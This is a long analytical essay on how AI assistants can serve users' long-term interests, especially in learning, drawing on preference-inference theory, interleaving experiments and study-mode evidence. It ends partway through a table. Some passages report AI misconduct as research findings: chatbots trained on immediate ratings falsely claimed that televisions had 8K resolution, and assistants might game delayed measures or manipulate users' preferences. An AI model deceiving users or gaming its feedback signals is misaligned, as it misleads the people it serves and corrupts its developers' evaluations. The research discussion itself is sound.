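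The theories disagree about the retired learner. Someone who believes in a list of goods may think this learner is missing something valuable. But a list can also include enjoyment, and on Parfit's combined view, mastery that the learner doesn't want would have little value. So a list theorist might want the assistant to try to interest the learner in the exercises, but would have little reason to want it to insist on them.

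### Preferences as evidence

Economists face a similar problem because they often judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson propose a way to do this without first choosing a theory of well-being. They treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people, since people often prefer what is good for them, but deny that satisfying a preference is what makes someone better off. The evidence is good when people are well informed, judge well and are choosing for their own benefit.

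If this is right, how far an assistant should defer depends on what the user is asking for. The statistics student knows best whether an explanation was too long or whether football examples are more fun, but is poorly placed to know which method will have taught them more by next month. Even a well-informed student can judge badly when tired, like the one who resolved on Sunday to attempt every problem but asked for a solution on Wednesday.

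People also make choices that aren't for their own benefit. A user who knows that a well-paid job would be better for them might still ask for help turning it down to care for a parent. This preference is poor evidence of what is good for the user, but the user hasn't made a mistake for the assistant to correct.

Weak evidence for one option also doesn't show that another is better. To recommend exercises, the assistant needs separate evidence, such as the experiments on study methods, and it may know little about this particular student. There may be reasons unrelated to evidence to respect a bad choice, such as a person's right to run their own life.

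Another difficulty is that deciding who judges well seems to require some idea of what is good for people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about attempts to correct preferences distorted by ignorance or addiction. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which choices to exclude, and the preferences themselves can't settle that. This matters little for the student, whose exam mark provides a check, but much more for someone choosing between careers.

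### Preferences that circumstances or assistants have shaped

Preferences are also weaker evidence of people's interests when people have adapted them to poor options. A pupil at a school with no maths teacher, for example, might come to prefer other subjects and be happy with them. This wouldn't show that the school served the pupil well, because the pupil might have adapted just as happily to a different set of subjects.

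Giving the pupil more information may not help, because there may be no false belief to correct. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people can adapt to their circumstances without becoming any better or worse informed.

Parfit suggests that a desire theorist should also count the desires a person would have had if things had gone differently. In his example, he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. He would regret neither choice, but he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have read the play. On this view, reading the play would be better for him, even if he goes to the party and never regrets it. Similarly, if the pupil would have loved maths with a good teacher, the pupil has missed something without feeling the loss. In practice, though, nobody can observe how the pupil would have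 felt.

An assistant can shape preferences too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people form some preferences by acting on them. For example, people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A student who is unsure how to study and gets a polished explanation every time may come to want only polished explanations.

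Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this kind of influence. In the model, an assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and updates it as they change, while its influence pulls the user back towards the picture. The chance that the user relies on the assistant is:

exp(−γd²)

Here d is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's understanding of them, and γ sets how quickly trust falls as that distance grows. When the two match exactly, d is zero and the user always relies on the assistant.

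The formula leaves out how well those values suit the user's circumstances. The user and the assistant can therefore agree perfectly while both lose touch with a changing world, which the researchers call a "trust trap". This result follows from how they built the model, so it isn't evidence that real users fall into the trap. But they cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated AI model shifted people's views on policy.

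If developers counted satisfying such preferences as success, an assistant could succeed by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy. In an extreme case Parfit describes, someone gives you a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful but leaves you with an intense desire for another dose each morning, and promises you a lifetime's supply. If every fulfilled desire adds to your well-being, the addiction makes your life better. Parfit finds this implausible and would count only desires about your life as a whole, which would include a desire not to be an addict.

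In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood counts toward well-being only desires for things that genuinely attract people, not for things they are merely disposed to pursue. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, discusses the distinction between satisfying people's existing desires and giving them new desires that are then satisfied. Someone who values only satisfying existing desires would give an assistant no credit for meeting a demand it had created.

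However, outside influence doesn't always make a preference suspect. Heathwood argues that someone who buys a gadget because of a late-night advert, and stays happy with it, has benefited. Good teachers also change what their students want, and the statistics student might come to enjoy exercises after a few weeks of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which kinds of influence are legitimate. Until we can tell, a user's satisfaction with habits an assistant encouraged is weak evidence that those habits are good for the user.

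### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that general-purpose assistants shouldn't treat a user's preferences as their ultimate target, because preferences change, conflict and sometimes don't determine which option to choose. They argue that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms.

One proposal is that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It recognises that the user's values can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and might refuse to help the user harm them.

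Such an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but it uses that knowledge to work out how to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. People who rate sample answers are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would want it themselves, so preference training may teach the model a standard for good answers more than anyone's personal wishes. But raters can be wrong about what is helpful.

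The student who asks for lectures values learning, and the request gets in the way of it, so under these norms a good assistant would begin by explaining this and offering exercises. It would have no such reason to raise the matter with the retired learner.

The norms give less guidance if the student hears the explanation and still wants a lecture. Putting the student's values first favours the exercises, while respecting the student's autonomy favours the lecture. The assistant's role could decide between them. People who sign up with a tutor expect to do some work they wouldn't have chosen, but someone who asks a general-purpose assistant the same question hasn't agreed to that. But many people use one assistant for both purposes and may not say which kind of help they want.

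Someone also has to write the norms, and a company could define a good assistant as one that people keep using. Requiring that the people affected agree to the norms would guard against this. They could agree that an assistant should tell students which study methods work without sharing a theory of well-being. They would find it harder to agree on whether it should encourage the retired learner to aim for mastery.

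## How can an assistant tell that a preference is working against the user?

The student with an exam and the retired learner sent the same request for lectures, and both may then read the explanations, skip the exercises and thank the assistant. This behaviour serves the retired learner's goal well but the student's poorly, and an assistant that sees only the behaviour can't tell the two users apart.

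### Why behaviour alone can't show it

Watching them for longer would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two things. A reward function, R, records how much a person values each thing they could do. A planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π:

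p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner makes this equation true, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person values. If the observer may assume any pattern of mistakes, skipping the exercises is therefore consistent with wanting to learn statistics, wanting a pleasant evening or even wanting to fail. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

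Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Suppose the student wants to pass and usually picks methods that work. An observer could instead say that the student wants to fail and is bad at it. This explanation reverses both the goal and the planner, so it predicts the same behaviour and takes hardly any more words to describe. Another very simple explanation is that the student wants to do exactly what they do, and so never makes a mistake. An assistant that treated every choice as the user's true wish would be assuming this last explanation.

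In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one possible hand of Bob's could beat, and she calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead her to make the same call.

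Most people could settle the question by watching Alice in other games, such as one where she knew Bob's cards, but only because they already assume a lot about how people think, for instance that Alice acts on what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and show that they can't be learned from observation alone.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for a small set of assumptions that would be enough. They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The reversed explanation still fits that assumption, so they add another: either the person is fairly good at getting what they want, or the observer knows the person's goal in some of the tasks. For the statistics student, a mock exam could be one of these tasks, because nearly everyone who sits one wants a high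 mark. If the student prepares for it by rereading notes and does badly, the assistant has evidence about how this student chooses study methods.

Shah and colleagues tested their approach on simulated agents moving around a grid. Learning an agent's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that represented the agent's planning was so imprecise that it reduced accuracy overall.

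An AI system that assumes the wrong bias when inferring what a user wants can reach absurd conclusions. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that instead attributed the delay to a weakness for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

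Knowing someone's bias can help an observer work out what they want. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would move away from a hole whatever their preferences, so the move doesn't reveal which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer that they prefer it.

### What a developer can learn from many users

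For study methods, a developer can avoid much of this guesswork by measuring results. It could randomly assign users to get either exercises or explanations by default, then invite everyone to take an unaided test a few weeks later.

Such a comparison can still mislead if more people drop out of one group than the other. If exercises drive away the weakest third of students, the rest will have a higher average score even if the exercises taught them nothing. The test also covers only what the developer chose, which may not be what a hobbyist cares about.

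Researchers can keep people involved for a few weeks, at least when they recruit them for a study. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. About 95 per cent came back two to three weeks later, with no sign that dropout differed between the groups. Getting advice on a problem temporarily lowered people's well-being, but by the follow-up the two groups did not differ. A survey straight after the conversation would have misrepresented the lasting effect.

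That trial relied on people's own reports, and some effects take longer to appear. Denton and colleagues describe a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI at first made them more productive but gradually eroded their expertise.

Developers can also change when they ask for ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some shopping-advice chatbots on ratings customers gave at the end of the conversation, before they knew whether their purchase was suitable, and others on ratings they gave after finding out. A larger language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes, because waiting for real purchases would have been slow.

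The chatbots trained on immediate ratings became misleading. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the options had it. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested one chatbot of each kind on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet and could ask the chatbot about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. The benefit score in the table is −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with higher scores the closer its price was to the cheapest suitable option.

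| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |
| Benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two chatbots had almost the same immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no problem. Hindsight feedback works here because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so raising a customer's hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's hindsight rating if the television lacks 8K.

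Shopping is an easy case, though, because the researchers told participants what they needed, and participants could see at once whether they had got it. A statistics student who gets 62 in the exam can't know what mark they would have got with another method, and might still give the diagrams five stars. Simulating the exam would require an accurate model of how people learn. If the model were based on the popular belief in learning styles, the simulation would show that the diagrams had worked.

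*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training on a much quicker signal, the user's next message. If a user complains that they asked for only a yes or no, the model recalculates how likely it would be to write each part of its answer given the complaint, and training treats the parts that become less likely as probable mistakes. This can correct errors that users notice, but a visual learner who is happy with the diagrams won't complain, even if the diagrams don't help them learn.

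Regret is also an unreliable sign. Sharma and colleagues found regret or other signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of the conversations they analysed. The true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets following the assistant may never go back to say so. Most users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still believed it. People can also regret good decisions that turned out badly, as when someone applies for a job on sound advice and doesn't get it.

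### What an assistant can learn about one user

An assistant can start by asking what the user is trying to achieve. Asking "Is this for an exam, or for interest?" would probably distinguish the student from the retired learner. But asking wouldn't reveal a mistaken belief about the method, because the student would sincerely say that lectures are the best way to prepare.

Some users also struggle to explain what they want. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) said they knew what they meant but not how to phrase it so the chatbot would understand. When a conversation went wrong, they often expressed dissatisfaction without explaining what the chatbot should change.

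A quiz can test the belief behind a preference, especially if the student first predicts their score. Suppose the student predicts 80 after a diagram lesson and scores 62, then predicts 70 after a mixed lesson and scores 68. Diagrams seem to make this student feel more prepared than they are. The first result alone wouldn't show whether diagrams caused the overconfidence or the student was overconfident about everything. To tell which method teaches better, the assistant also has to compare the scores, because a student could be overconfident after diagrams and still learn more from them.

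Temptation shows up as a gap between what people plan to do and what they choose when the time comes. For example, a student might resolve on Sunday to attempt every problem, then ask for a solution on Wednesday.

One change of mind is weak evidence, since the student may have learned on Tuesday about an early shift. But new information should sometimes make the student keener on exercises, so if they plan exercises every Sunday and ask for solutions every Wednesday, temptation becomes a more likely explanation. Even then, Sunday's plan could be the mistake. Like the graduate student with the paper, this student may keep underestimating how long the work takes or how tired they will be by midweek.

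### How often a warning would be wrong

An assistant could combine such clues into a detector that flags users whose preferences seem to be harming them. Suppose that 20 per cent of users have a harmful preference, and that the detector flags 80 per cent of them but also 15 per cent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful preference | 160 | 40 | 200 |
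| No harmful preference | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Of the 280 people flagged, 120 (about 43 per cent) have nothing wrong with their preference. The detector is right about most users with a problem and most users without one, but the second group is four times as large, so even a small error rate there produces many false flags.

The rarer the problem, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. If only 5 per cent of users had a harmful preference, about 78 per cent of the people flagged would not have one. Nobody knows how many users have harmful preferences about study methods. Among the severe problems that Sharma and colleagues looked for, the most common was the potential for a seriously distorted view of reality, which appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, more than 99 per cent of this detector's flags would be false alarms.

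A second check helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the assistant gives the 280 flagged users another test that is equally accurate. It would flag 128 of the 160 with a harmful preference and only 18 of the other 120, so about 12 per cent of those flagged twice would have no harmful preference. However, the two checks together would miss 72 of the original 200 users with one. Their errors are also unlikely to be fully unrelated, because a hobbyist who never does exercises looks like a struggling student by several measures.

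Published accuracy figures can make a detector look better than it is. Sharma and colleagues report that their AI classifier came within one severity level of human judges more than 95 per cent of the time. But the scale has only four levels, so a classifier could rate every mild case as moderate and still count as agreeing. This level of accuracy is good enough for studying broad patterns, as they did, but not for telling a particular user that something is wrong.

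### A test for the visual learner

The visual learner could find out more directly by trying both formats. For each topic, the assistant would choose at random whether to teach with diagrams only or with a mixture of diagrams, words and calculations. The student would spend the same time on each topic and take a short, unaided quiz with exam-style questions a week later. If the student chose the format instead, they would probably pick diagrams for the topics that suit diagrams, such as the shapes of distributions.

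The difficulty is that quiz marks vary for many other reasons. Some topics are harder, and on some days the student is tired. Suppose the student's marks vary from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 15. A standard formula gives the approximate number of topics needed for each format:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / d)²

Here d is the true difference, in marks, between the formats. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where there is none to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one.

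| True difference between formats | Topics needed in total |
|---|---|
| 6 marks | 196 |
| 9 marks | 88 |
| 12 marks | 50 |
| 15 marks | 32 |

The student would need almost 200 topics to establish a difference of six marks, as in the invented course in the first section, and an introductory course might have 20. With 20 topics, the worse format would score higher about one time in five. Pairing topics of similar difficulty and flipping the coin within each pair would help. If this removed half of the variation, the student would need about 98 topics, which is still far too many.

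A developer has a much easier task. If 1,000 students each tried just six topics, the developer could combine their results to estimate the average difference to within about one mark.

The assistant can use that average as a starting point and adjust it for the student's own results. Suppose mixed lessons are better by six marks on average, and that this advantage varies between people with a standard deviation of 5. The student completes 20 topics and does four marks better with diagrams. The uncertainty in that result, its standard error, is about 6.7 marks, so the student's own result gets a weight of:

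5² / (5² + 6.7²) ≈ 0.36

The best estimate then favours mixed lessons by about 2.4 marks (0.64 × 6 − 0.36 × 4). There is still about a 27 per cent chance that diagrams are better for this student. The assistant would therefore have some reason to recommend mixed lessons, but less than before the test.

The student will know which format they are using during the test, so they may try harder with diagrams, expecting them to work. If that extra effort lasts, it is an advantage of diagrams for this student, even though learning styles don't explain it. The test also requires the student to learn roughly half the topics by whichever method is worse.

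### Noise, privacy and gaming

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose that developers offer an optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. They consider the objection that long-term measurement is too noisy and too intrusive. Follow-up surveys can be sparse and biased, and a company that needs them at scale has a reason to watch its users closely.

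They agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that developers already optimise for things like engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives in the long run without anyone checking how. They call for opt-in outcome measures that collect as little data as possible and protect privacy.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the current approach is neutral, but it doesn't reduce the noise. Data from many users can reduce the noise in averages, but not in the results for one student with 20 topics. Asking people to opt in could also skew the results, because those who agree to a follow-up quiz may already be more serious about studying than those who don't.

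How intrusive the measurement is depends on what the developer wants to know. The test for the visual learner records only a topic, a format and a mark, all of which the student can see. Looking for regret means analysing conversations about people's relationships. Sharma and colleagues used software to summarise conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them. For privacy, they also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user who sent a drafted message in one conversation regretted it in another.

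Delayed measures, like engagement, can become unreliable once a developer trains a model to do well on them. A tutor rewarded for students' quiz marks a week later could drill them on the likely questions, and an adviser rewarded for low regret could persuade people that their bad decisions were good.

Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups first to evaluate assistants, and to train them only where researchers have shown that the measures are valid. They also describe signals that are easier to collect, such as a model's prediction of the outcome from part of a conversation. An assistant could learn to exploit errors in those predictions, as it can with predictions of what users will like. One safeguard is to check the assistant against a quiz that was not used to train it, much as the Harvard physics researchers kept their test questions from the instructors.

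## Is it enough to tell users and let them choose?

An assistant that suspects a user's preference is mistaken could say so and then do whatever the user decides. For example, it could tell the visual learner that research gives little support to learning styles and that the exam will require calculations. This is the mildest response, and if it worked reliably, assistants would seldom need a stronger one. Psychologists have tested this approach thoroughly on one mistake, the belief that grouping examples teaches more than mixing them.

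### Telling people that mixing works

Yan, Bjork and Bjork (2016), in *On the Difficulty of Mending Metacognitive Illusions*, tried to talk people out of this belief. They repeated the painters experiment, grouping some painters' works and mixing others'. After the test in Experiment 3, one group heard nothing about earlier research. A second group read that 90 per cent of people learn better with mixing. A third also read that grouping might feel easier, and a fourth read all of this plus a full explanation of why mixing helps. Everyone then said which method had led to better learning.

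Six of the 29 people who were told nothing judged mixing better, as did 13 of the 31 who read only the figure and 16 of the 31 who read the full explanation. The information helped, but about half of those who read the full explanation still didn't accept the answer they had just read. The table shows the percentage who judged mixing better in this experiment and the next three.

| | No information | "90 per cent" figure | Figure, and grouping feels easier | Full explanation |
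|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3 | 21% | 42% | 30% | 52% |
| Experiment 4 | 0% | 21% | 24% | 43% |
| Experiment 5 | 11% | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| Experiment 6 | 46% | not tested | not tested | 75% |

The researchers suspected that people weren't connecting their test results with how they had studied. In Experiment 4 they asked people, after every answer, whether that painter's work had been grouped or mixed. This didn't help, because people who had just got an answer wrong tended to say "mixed", even when the work had been grouped. Of those who read the 90 per cent figure without the full explanation, 78 per cent still said grouping was at least as good, in effect counting themselves among the other 10 per cent.

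In Experiment 5, gold and black frames showed which method each painting belonged to. Nearly everyone remembered what the frames meant, but most people in every group still didn't choose mixing.

Experiment 6 separated the methods completely. People studied six painters one way and took a test, then studied six others the other way and took a second test. This time, most people who also read the full explanation judged mixing better (59 of 79), compared with 35 of 76 who read nothing.

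Among people who read the explanation, 93 per cent chose mixing if they had tried it first, but only 56 per cent did if they had started with grouping. Practice may account for the difference. People who began with mixing scored 77 per cent on average, then fell to 64 per cent with grouping despite having more practice at the task. People who began with grouping rose from 64 to 71 per cent, and could attribute the improvement to practice rather than to mixing.

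### Were these learners unreasonable?

Some of them may have had results that misleadingly favored grouping. In Experiment 2, Yan and colleagues told 75 people how many of 24 new paintings they had identified for each method. Forty-five people had done better with mixing, 20 with grouping, and 10 equally well with both.

Mixing could still have helped most of those 20 people, and perhaps all of them. It raised the average score from 37 to 48 per cent. If it truly helped everyone by those 11 points, luck in answering 24 questions would still make roughly 12 of the 75 score higher with grouping, and about seven would tie. Each method also covered only six painters, so a person might happen to find one set easier.

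Experiment 3 had only six questions for each method, which made individual results much noisier. The average scores were 42 per cent with grouping and 52 per cent with mixing. If those were everyone's true chances of getting a question right, only about 52 per cent of people would score higher with mixing. About 26 per cent would score higher with grouping, and the rest would tie.

Someone who scored higher with grouping therefore had some reason to think they were an exception, but not much. Suppose that one person in ten really does learn better from grouping, by the same margin. After such a result, the chance of being one of them is:

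(0.1 × 0.52) / (0.1 × 0.52 + 0.9 × 0.26) ≈ 0.18

That is higher than 10 per cent, but this person should still bet on mixing.

Noise also can't explain most of the resistance, because across Experiments 3 to 5, people who had scored higher with mixing were not significantly more likely to say that it was better, whatever they had read.

People were also more sceptical of results that favoured mixing. In Experiment 2, 12 of the 20 people who did better with grouping credited the method. Of the 45 who did better with mixing, only 16 credited the method, while 20 said those painters had been easier. That suspicion is equally reasonable for either result, and the average gap was larger for the people who did better with mixing (24 points, against 13).

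Their starting belief was reasonable, since most textbooks and teachers group material by topic, and people with a well-founded belief should be slower to accept contrary evidence. But they seem to have held it too firmly. The visual learner could respond to a warning similarly, agreeing that learning styles don't matter for most people but adding that pictures have always worked for them.

### Information that changes what people do

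In *Long-Lasting Effects of an Instructional Intervention on Interleaving Preference in Inductive Learning* (2022), Sun, Shi and colleagues showed students in Beijing a chart of their own scores beside a chart of the results of the original painters study. They told everyone that mixing is more effective, and told students whose own scores favoured grouping that this might be random error. A control group read about an unrelated finding.

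In four experiments with 60 students each, 75 to 83 per cent at first thought grouping was better. After reading the instructions, 60 to 70 per cent thought mixing was better. The students who read the instructions also chose mixing for about two thirds of the new painters or butterfly species they had to learn, compared with about a third in the control group. The effect was still there a day later. Sun and colleagues think the 90 per cent figure failed because it let people count themselves as exceptions.

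The improvement in learning was much smaller. Across the four experiments combined, the instructions raised test scores by 4.6 percentage points, and the true effect could be close to zero. One reason for the small gain is that participants still chose grouping a third of the time.

Another reason is that people can follow good advice badly. Sun's students picked a method for each painter in advance, and the computer arranged the pictures. In *Instructional Intervention Effects on Interleaving Preference and Distance During Self-Regulated Inductive Learning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) let students choose each picture as they went along. In the first two experiments, students who read similar instructions switched between painters or species more often than the control group but scored no better. They had often switched among only a few painters or species. In the third experiment, the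 researchers specifically recommended mixing many categories, and students scored 57 per cent, against 50 per cent in the control group. "Mix your practice" may also be too vague for the statistics student, but an assistant could give them a shuffled set of problems.

Explaining a mistaken feeling about learning doesn't always correct it. People expect to remember words in large type better than words in small type, although size makes little or no difference. In *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf (2026) gave people three rounds of study and testing, with feedback on which words they had recalled and, in two of the four experiments, an explanation of the illusion. Neither the feedback nor the explanation reliably corrected people's predictions. The researchers conclude from earlier studies that feedback on test results can improve people's overall judgement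 of a method but not their predictions for individual items. If so, a student might accept that self-testing works and still feel, while rereading a page, that they are learning it well.

Deslauriers and colleagues tried a longer explanation in a real physics course taught with active learning. Near the start of the course, the instructor gave a 20-minute presentation on the evidence for active learning and on how the feeling of learning can mislead. At the end of the semester, over 65 per cent of students said their feelings about the effectiveness of active learning had improved significantly, and 75 per cent said the presentation had helped them see it more favourably.

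These figures sound better than most of Yan's, but they are weaker evidence. The researchers don't describe a comparison group that took the same course without the presentation, and a semester of active classes might have changed students' minds anyway. Students were also reporting that they had changed their minds after an instructor had told them which view the evidence supported. Even a sincere report wouldn't show that they studied differently afterwards. In the team's earlier interviews, 14 of 17 students said that seeing the results of the lecture experiment would affect how they studied, but that was an intention too.

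An assistant could combine what worked in these experiments. It could have the student learn one topic with each method, test the student on both, show the scores, and explain the research and how uncertain the student's own result is. Explaining that uncertainty matters because some of Sun's success came from telling students with contrary results, without qualification, that mixing was the more effective method. An honest assistant can't always say that, because the user might really be an exception.

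### People who already know better

When people already think that what they want is bad for them, telling them so corrects no mistake. The chess players who kept pressing the button told researchers that overusing it would hold them back. Many students may be in the same position. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT* reports that Drew Bent, who works on education at Anthropic, said students interviewed about AI tools often worry that shortcuts will stunt their intellectual growth.

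A reminder can still help someone who has forgotten a resolution. But the student who asks for a solution on Wednesday usually hasn't forgotten Sunday's plan. Changing how easy each option is at that moment could help the student.

One way is to change the *default*, which is what happens if the user does nothing. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms on Eedi, a learning platform. When students in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform started a tutoring chat instead of showing a written hint. Students could cancel the chat at any time. A general assistant could similarly answer a practice problem with a hint and give the full solution on request.

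Defaults work best on people who have no strong preference. They also help people who are only slightly tempted, because asking again takes a little effort. But having to press a button didn't deter the chess players. Whether it is paternalistic to set a default for someone's own good is a separate question.

### Requiring a first attempt

A stronger measure is to withhold help until the user has tried. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this kind of design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to make decisions about healthier meals, some with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Simple designs showed the suggestion with supporting information, such as an explanation. The others made people think first by having them decide before seeing the suggestion, making them wait for it, or showing it only when they requested it.

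People followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions with the designs that made them think than with the simple designs. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance most, so a developer who chose by user ratings would probably drop the ones that worked best. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may do less for those who most want to avoid it.

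The experiment measured decisions people made with an AI available, not what they could do later without it. The Harvard physics classes provide more direct support on learning, since the active classes differed from the lectures in having students attempt each problem first.

People can also satisfy a requirement without doing the work. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) reports an experiment in which MBA students had to talk to an AI tool before two of their case discussions. In each session, 92 to 99 per cent of the assigned students started a conversation, but only 38 to 67 per cent kept one going for at least ten minutes. A statistics student who must enter an attempt before seeing the solution could type "5" and move on. An assistant could ask for the working instead, but that would waste the time of a beginner who doesn't know where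 to start.

### Limits people set for themselves

The student could also set the rule themselves, for example by telling the assistant on Sunday not to give a full solution that week until they have shown two lines of working. The chess players could have limited themselves to three uses of the button per game. With a limit like this, the assistant doesn't have to work out what is good for the user, because the user has already said.

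Research on deadlines suggests that people want such limits but don't always benefit from them. In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found that people would set themselves deadlines with penalties for lateness and did better work with them, though they didn't choose the best deadlines. In a later field experiment, Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman also found strong demand for self-imposed deadlines, but these didn't seem to make students more likely to complete their tasks.

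The student can get around a limit on one assistant by opening another. The limit can also be too rigid, since Sunday's plan didn't allow for the early shift on Thursday. The student might therefore prefer a delay to a ban. If the assistant waited ten minutes before lifting the limit, a student with a good reason would lose little, and one who was just tempted might have started working on the problem by then.

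### Do students use study modes?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer users a version of this choice. ChatGPT's study mode, Claude's Learning Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning guide students with questions and hints instead of giving answers straight away. According to the Axios article *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), if a student asks for the answer in study mode, ChatGPT reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn. But students can switch the mode off at any point in the conversation.

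OpenAI hopes that students will keep using study mode because they see that they learn faster with it, a feedback loop that a company representative describes in Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT ‘study mode’ feature aims to encourage critical thinking*. The painters experiments give reason to doubt this, because most people who did better with mixing didn't notice why. Students would be more likely to see a benefit if the mode tested them later and compared the results with those from ordinary chats.

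The three companies don't appear to have published how many students use these modes or how often they switch them off, but evidence from other tools suggests that many students would. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and educational AI tools. When a tool offered guidance, students ignored it in 49 per cent of cases, reworded the question to avoid it in 21 per cent, and asked directly for the answer in 18 per cent. Students also moved from exploring ideas towards extracting answers when assessments were due.

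*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes an assistant for computer science courses with general, homework and practice modes. Students held 54 per cent of their conversations in homework mode and used practice mode least. Their preferences don't fully explain this, because the assistant steered homework questions into homework mode and did nothing similar for practice. Teachers may be able to steer students too. Medzerian's *AI is changing how students learn* (2025) reports on a University of Southern California study, which found that most students used AI tools as shortcuts unless their professors actively guided them towards more thoughtful use.

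Students who do switch on a study mode may not learn more. OpenAI ran a randomised study with over 300 college students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams, and its *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* calls the early results encouraging. But Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* points out that only the microeconomics students did better than with traditional methods. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates in which merely having access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

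The modes may also have been poorly matched to individual students. *TeachLM* (2025) reports an informal hands-on test of all three, using the versions available that year, in which the assistants spent almost no time finding out what a student already knew or wanted to achieve. Without asking, a study mode can't determine whether a student needs a worked example or is ready to attempt the problem alone.

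An opt-in mode also tends to attract people who already want to put in the effort. A student with a mistaken preference sees no reason to switch it on, and one who is tempted can switch it off. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* described a plan to train the behaviour directly into the company's main models once OpenAI had learned what works best, which would reach both students. But people who only want working code to sort their photographs could also get questions and hints, unless the model can detect that they aren't trying to learn.

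## When is it paternalistic to put the user's interest before the request?

A student who asks for a solution and gets a hint instead may learn more. People often call this paternalistic, usually as a criticism. *Paternalism* means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. A paternalistic act can still be justified, so it helps to settle which acts are paternalistic before asking which are wrong.

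### Five ways to put the interest first

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. An act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person hasn't consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will promote that person's good. The table applies these conditions to a student who asks an assistant for the full solution to a practice problem.

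| What the assistant does | Does it interfere? | Does the student consent? | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests trying first, but gives the solution | No | Not needed | No |
| Gives a hint, and the solution if the student asks again | Hardly | Can easily decline | Probably not |
| Gives the solution only after an attempt | Yes, by adding a condition | Only if they agreed to the rule | Usually, but mildly |
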